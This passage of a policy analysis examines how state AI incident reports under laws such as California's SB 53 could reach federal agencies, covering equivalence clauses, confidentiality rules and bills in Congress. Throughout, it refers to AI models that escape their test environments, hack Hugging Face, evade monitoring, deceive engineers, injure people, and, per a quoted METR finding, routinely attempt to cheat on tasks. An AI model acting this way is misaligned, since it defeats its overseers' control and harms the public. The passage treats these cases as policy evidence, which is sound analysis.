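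Agreement on definitions can also fail when the facts are politically awkward. KFF's *How Is The Federal Government Counting Measles Deaths?* (2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the federal health secretary, changed how the government counts measles deaths in 2026 after Pennsylvania reported four. The states and the administration disagree at least as sharply over AI policy, so a federal agency might dispute a state's description of an incident even if both had agreed on a reporting form.

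The hardest difference to overcome is that the developer may be the only one who knows about an AI incident. EPA's *Emergency Response and Recognizing Hazardous Substance Releases* notes that police officers, firefighters and passers-by sometimes discover chemical releases before the company reports them. In Indianapolis, laboratories reported many of the disease cases that doctors did not. A model's escape may produce no smell or sick patient to alert outsiders, and the cloud company renting out the servers might mistake the activity for that of an ordinary customer.

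Outsiders can also check spill reporting more easily than AI incident reporting. Cal OES publishes records of the spills called in to its Warning Center since 1993, so a journalist can find out whether a company reported one. AI incident reports are exempt from public records laws. Adding a federal number for developers to call would not help if a developer failed to notice an escape, or noticed it and didn't report it.

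## Proposals for connecting state reports to federal agencies

A state would not have to relay a report to the federal government if the developer had already sent it there. The federal equivalence clauses in all three state AI laws allow for this, but they have had little effect because no suitable federal standard seems to exist. Other proposals would make developers report more, or would give a federal office the power to act on the reports it receives.

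### Reporting to a federal agency instead of the state

Under the California text published by Counsel Stack, Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Under California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, Cal OES would first publish a draft and take public comments for at least 45 days.

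A developer then opts in by declaring to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard. From that point, following the standard satisfies California's reporting section, including the 24-hour rule. The developer can later withdraw, and Cal OES must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

Suppose CAISI required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and Cal OES designated that rule. On 1 June, a developer that has opted in learns that an escaped model has injured somebody. It tells CAISI by 4 June but does not have to tell Cal OES, because California's law accepts a federal standard that does not require a report to the state. The federal government hears first, which is what a responder would want. But Cal OES cannot review an incident it has not heard about, so the incident would also be missing from its annual report, which covers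 only reviewed incidents.

Enforcement would also be awkward. A developer that opts in and then ignores the federal standard violates California law, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But he would first have to learn that the developer had sent CAISI nothing, and California's law gives him no right to see CAISI's files. New York reduced this problem by requiring a copy of each federal report. Cal OES could get a similar result by refusing to designate any standard that doesn't keep the state informed, since the law allows it to designate standards but doesn't require it to.

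Because guidance documents qualify, the clause could also turn voluntary federal advice into a binding duty. If the White House's AI task force put its request for reports of rogue behavior into written guidance with a deadline, and Cal OES designated that guidance, a developer that had opted in would break California law by ignoring it. Cal OES is less likely to designate CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents. That law would not cover a model that helped somebody make a pathogen, so Cal OES would struggle to call it equivalent.

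No state appears to have designated a federal standard yet. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, which covers all three clauses, describes designation as a future step for state agencies. A developer that wanted to report only once would need all three states to designate a standard, and Illinois could designate only one that also required comparable audits.

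The law firm also thinks the clauses make a state law less likely to conflict with federal law, because the state accepts compliance with the federal rule. When the two conflict, courts sometimes find that the federal law overrides the state law, even though Congress did not say so. But the consultancy KPMG considers it unclear whether the option to defer to federal rules protects the state laws from challenge by the current administration.

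### Wider triggers and fuller reports

Changing who receives reports would not help with events that nobody has to report, such as a harmless escape without deception. Arnold and Llerena would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if it hurt nobody. They point out that "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to prove, so either would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. The duty to report would instead depend on how much an event could change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their examples are information that is unexpected, that points to advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposes a failure of safety or security.

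Arnold and Llerena want the reports to contain much more detail. For the July breach at Hugging Face, they ask how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the agents toward escaping, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether any harm was continuing. A federal responder would need the answer about continuing harm first. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency rulemaking power to require such details and investigative power to obtain details the rules did not anticipate.

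A test this broad could produce many reports. Arnold and Llerena quote a finding by the research group METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a safety failure, Cal OES could receive thousands of reports and overlook one about a model running on someone else's servers. Arnold and Llerena would address this by making most reporting light and periodic and letting companies combine and anonymize their reports. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the company would send a simple notice first and the details later.

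Relaxed reporting timelines are a good answer to the fear of over-reporting, but the proposal applies them too broadly. It includes the Hugging Face breach among events that "may allow for more relaxed reporting timelines". This is reasonable for the breach itself, which was over before OpenAI understood it, but not for the earlier warnings. Agents reached the internet in late May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so a quarterly report of the first event could easily have arrived after the second. A short, quick notice would suit an escape better, even one that looks harmless.

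*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November guide by Ziosi and others, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that governments can avoid acting too early or too late. A report can serve that purpose even if it reaches federal agencies months later, and Ziosi and others expect California's experience to inform federal policy. But Cal OES will receive reports that can wait through the same portal as those that need an immediate telephone call, so someone would have to sort them. The guide rightly treats triage as an early design choice, though triage will not help much if the analyst who spots an emergency does not know which federal office to notify.

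California could expand its reporting rules fairly soon, as the November recommendations propose. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). But California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A faster start requires a two-thirds vote or an unusual route such as a budget bill or emergency powers. If lawmakers passed a new definition by the ordinary route in 2027, it would apply from January 2028.

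### Sharing with "capable actors"

Arnold and Llerena also want information to reach "capable actors", their term for decision-makers who can assess, verify and act on it. These would include the federal government, governors, legislatures, close allies and companies exposed to the same software flaw.

Allies might also send information back to the United States. The European Union's AI Office will soon receive information about AI incidents under the EU AI Act, which allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. A federal agency could eventually learn about an American company's incident from European authorities before California reports it.

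The advice matters most for internal-use summaries, which officials in California and Illinois have no clear permission to share. Arnold and Llerena do not propose a deadline for forwarding a report or choose a federal office to receive it. Lawmakers could set a deadline by copying CIRCIA's 24-hour rule for sharing among federal agencies. They could also require Cal OES to agree with federal agencies in advance on who takes the first call.

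Companies might write less candid reports if they expected federal officials to read them, because the federal government can act against developers, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Arnold and Llerena respond that anonymous, aggregated reports can make openness less risky. Such reports could help officials learn about general trends, but a responder trying to find a runaway model has to know which company to call.

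### Using platforms that already exist

Narayan would first connect the states to one another. He is concerned with models that companies use internally, which may be more powerful than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. He proposes that New York's financial regulator share confidential safety reports about these models through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which he argues would not require new legislation. The plan would make good use of the contacts DIGIT's department already has among financial regulators.

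The plan is for states to share information with one another, and it is uncertain whether federal agencies could also use the platform. New York's law does not prevent this, but CISA, the FBI and CAISI do not supervise banks, so they would presumably need special access. Confidentiality rules designed for financial records also might not protect a report about an escaped model. Both issues would need to be resolved before DIGIT could rely on the platform in an emergency.

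Even among states, sharing might be mostly one-way. The California and Illinois laws probably do not let officials send incident reports to other states, so New York could send its reports to California and get none back. Sharing reports more widely would still help officials notice when two reports describe the same incident, and officials in any state that received a copy might call the FBI. But it would also give more people a chance to leak the report, and few of them could do anything about a model on a rented server.

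The White House's AI Action Plan calls for an AI-focused Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The center would coordinate the sharing of threat intelligence across critical infrastructure sectors. It could give Cal OES an obvious place to send the technical details of an attack. But Cal OES would want to share a company's confidential account of how its model evaded monitoring with the two federal offices without also sending it to every power company in the network.

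### A federal office that can respond

Better reporting routes are of limited use if the receiving agency can only give advice. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls California's law a good first step but criticizes it for having no emergency response mechanism. The law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it identifies from a model already in use. The group wants any federal law to authorize government experts to plan for and respond to an AI catastrophe, and to give them the legal powers they need to do so.

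Improvising, as the government did with export controls in June, may not be enough when a copy of a model has already left its developer's computers. Export controls would do much less in that case than in June, when Anthropic knew where its models were and could withdraw them. Responders might need authority to make a cloud company preserve evidence or shut down a server within hours, and they would need to have practiced using it.

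A stronger objection is that emergency powers are easy to misuse. An official could halt a rival company's model for political reasons, or use a minor incident as an excuse to inspect a developer's secrets. Congress could reduce this risk with short time limits and quick court review. Those safeguards would take work to design, which is a reason to write them before an emergency.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns that a bad federal definition would be hard to fix. State legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of substantive bills a year and can correct a mistake, but amending a federal law can take years even when people agree on the need. The group would therefore let an agency adjust which incidents developers must report. If Congress copied SB 53, a developer might still have no duty under federal law to report a harmless escape long after California had begun requiring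 such reports.

### The case for a single federal channel

Some members of Congress would prefer a single set of national rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following month, Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It aimed to set uniform standards for incident reporting and other duties and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

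The argument is especially strong for incident reports. With one federal channel, a developer would write one report instead of reporting to four state offices, and could spend the time saved on containing the model. Federal analysts could also compare incidents at several companies without waiting for states to forward reports.

The main danger is that Congress closes the state channels before a federal one works. If the state duties ended in January and the federal office opened the following year, developers would not have to report incidents to anyone in between. Even after it opened, the federal office could be understaffed or report to officials who would rather not hear bad news. The system for chemical spills avoids relying on one office by requiring companies to call both state and federal authorities. A common form and a shared reference number for each incident would remove much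 of the inconvenience of reporting twice.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, urged the Senate to set a federal floor that would let states add stricter rules. They opposed eliminating strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards" and complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

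### The three bills in Congress

By December, the most prominent bills had moved toward the coalition's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and finds that none overrides stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

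| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
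| Recipient of incident reports | Probably the new regulator | Probably the new regulator | Probably the new regulator |
| Effect on stronger state laws | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place |

Hashim and colleagues do not give a recipient or a deadline for incident reports under any of the bills, so the recipient is inferred from the bills' structure. Obernolte promised "timely reporting of serious safety incidents" under the original FRONTIER Act, but that phrase does not set a deadline. For a responder, whether reports are due within 24 hours or only in a "timely" manner could matter more than anything else in the bill.

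If the Commerce regulator received reports directly, the federal government would no longer depend on a state official's decision to forward one. The regulator would still have to involve the FBI for a criminal intrusion or CISA for an attack on a hospital. A report could be delayed at Commerce, as it might have been at Cal OES, unless Congress also required the regulator to pass it on.

Developers would still report to the states under any of these bills. A state could later use its equivalence clause to designate the new federal reporting rule as equivalent. New York would then receive copies of federal reports, but California might not. The effect on state rules weaker than the federal ones, such as California's 15-day deadline, is less clear. If both the state and federal rules applied, a developer could comply by sending both governments the same early report.

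The SAFE AI Act might reduce the need for reports because government evaluators would already be inside the company. They would test models before public release and also before internal use, which matters because the unreleased model did most of the hacking in July. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have heard that agents had reached the internet, although testing a model is a different job from monitoring its logs. CAISI, which would have a central role under the bill, would need a much larger staff to place many people in each company.

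Time is a serious problem for all three. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors published only an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and had a discussion draft by early December. Schiff announced his bill on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

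The bills will also need Republican votes in the Senate or the President's signature, and more likely both. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte is still talking with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill. Leaving state laws alone may please safety groups but lose some of the support that a single national standard attracted.

### Keeping a forwarded report confidential

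Any proposal that still has states forward reports to federal agencies must also protect those reports after they leave the state. State exemptions from public records laws do not bind a federal agency, so anyone could request the agency's copy of a report under the federal Freedom of Information Act. A state lawyer who did not know how the agency would protect the report might reasonably ask for more time before the state sends it.

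The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A description of a developer's security system would probably be exempt. A statement that a model injured a patient is harder to call commercial, and the agency might have to release that part.

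A copy held by the FBI could be better protected from disclosure. Another exemption covers information that a confidential source gives a criminal law enforcement agency during a criminal investigation, and the act expressly includes state agencies as possible sources. CAISI does not investigate crimes, so the same report would be easier to obtain from CAISI unless part of it was classified. Cal OES might therefore find it legally safer to call the FBI, even when CAISI's testers would understand the model better.

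Another route is CISA's program for critical infrastructure information, which operates under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. The program can protect information about the security of critical infrastructure that someone submits voluntarily with an express request for protection. SB 53 reports are compulsory, but the federal definition of "voluntary" depends on whether the federal agency used its own power to demand the information. A developer could therefore argue that a report required by California still counts as voluntary under the federal definition.

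Cal OES probably could not make the request on the developer's behalf. The simplest solution would be for the developer to send CISA a copy of the report with the request attached. Cal OES could encourage this by adding a reminder to its reporting form. The program would suit a report about a model inside a water plant's controls, but a report about a model that only deceived the developer's engineers might have too little to do with infrastructure to fit.

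The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers state governments as well as companies, and exempts shared technical signs of an attack from public disclosure. That would let Cal-CSIC send CISA the internet addresses an escaped model was using, but it would not protect other details of the incident. The act lapsed in the autumn of 2025 before Congress revived it for a few months. The June 2026 draft described by GovTech would have extended the act through fiscal year 2035, but a long-term extension was still unsettled in November. A state office would have to confirm that the act was in force before relying on it.

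State and federal officials could reduce the uncertainty with a written agreement on how to mark, store and share AI reports. The agreement could not override the Freedom of Information Act, but it would provide the assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court considered important. Congress could do more by exempting AI incident reports from disclosure, whether they came from developers or states, much as it exempted CIRCIA reports. The exemption would make it harder for journalists to check what the government knew, so lawmakers would have good reason to pair it with public summaries.

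### The dispute between the White House and the states

These arrangements would require cooperation between state and federal governments that disagree about whether the state laws should exist. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act could conflict with the administration's efforts to limit state AI regulation. The December 2025 executive order does not itself cancel any state law. JD Supra explains that a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, and that companies should assume they must comply in the meantime.

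California's language has been just as hostile. When Governor Newsom announced the November recommendations, he said that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Federal officials might see an incident report from Cal OES as help with an emergency, or as evidence for Newsom's side of the argument.

The dispute is not publicly known to have stopped a state from sharing an AI incident report or a federal agency from accepting one. About eight months after the executive order, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES described direct coordination with CISA and the FBI, which is modest evidence that working relationships have survived. Some personal links also remain. Rob Reich, one of the four experts who advised on California's recommendations, was previously a senior advisor to the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI.

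The risk is greatest at the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. According to Moses, the department's task force for challenging state AI laws counts California's among its targets. An FBI agent who receives an urgent call from California officials has good reason to focus on the intrusion rather than the legal dispute. Over time, though, lawyers on both sides might become more careful about written agreements and staff exchanges, since those could become evidence in a lawsuit. If a court struck down SB 53's reporting duty in such a case, Cal OES would have only voluntary reports to pass on.
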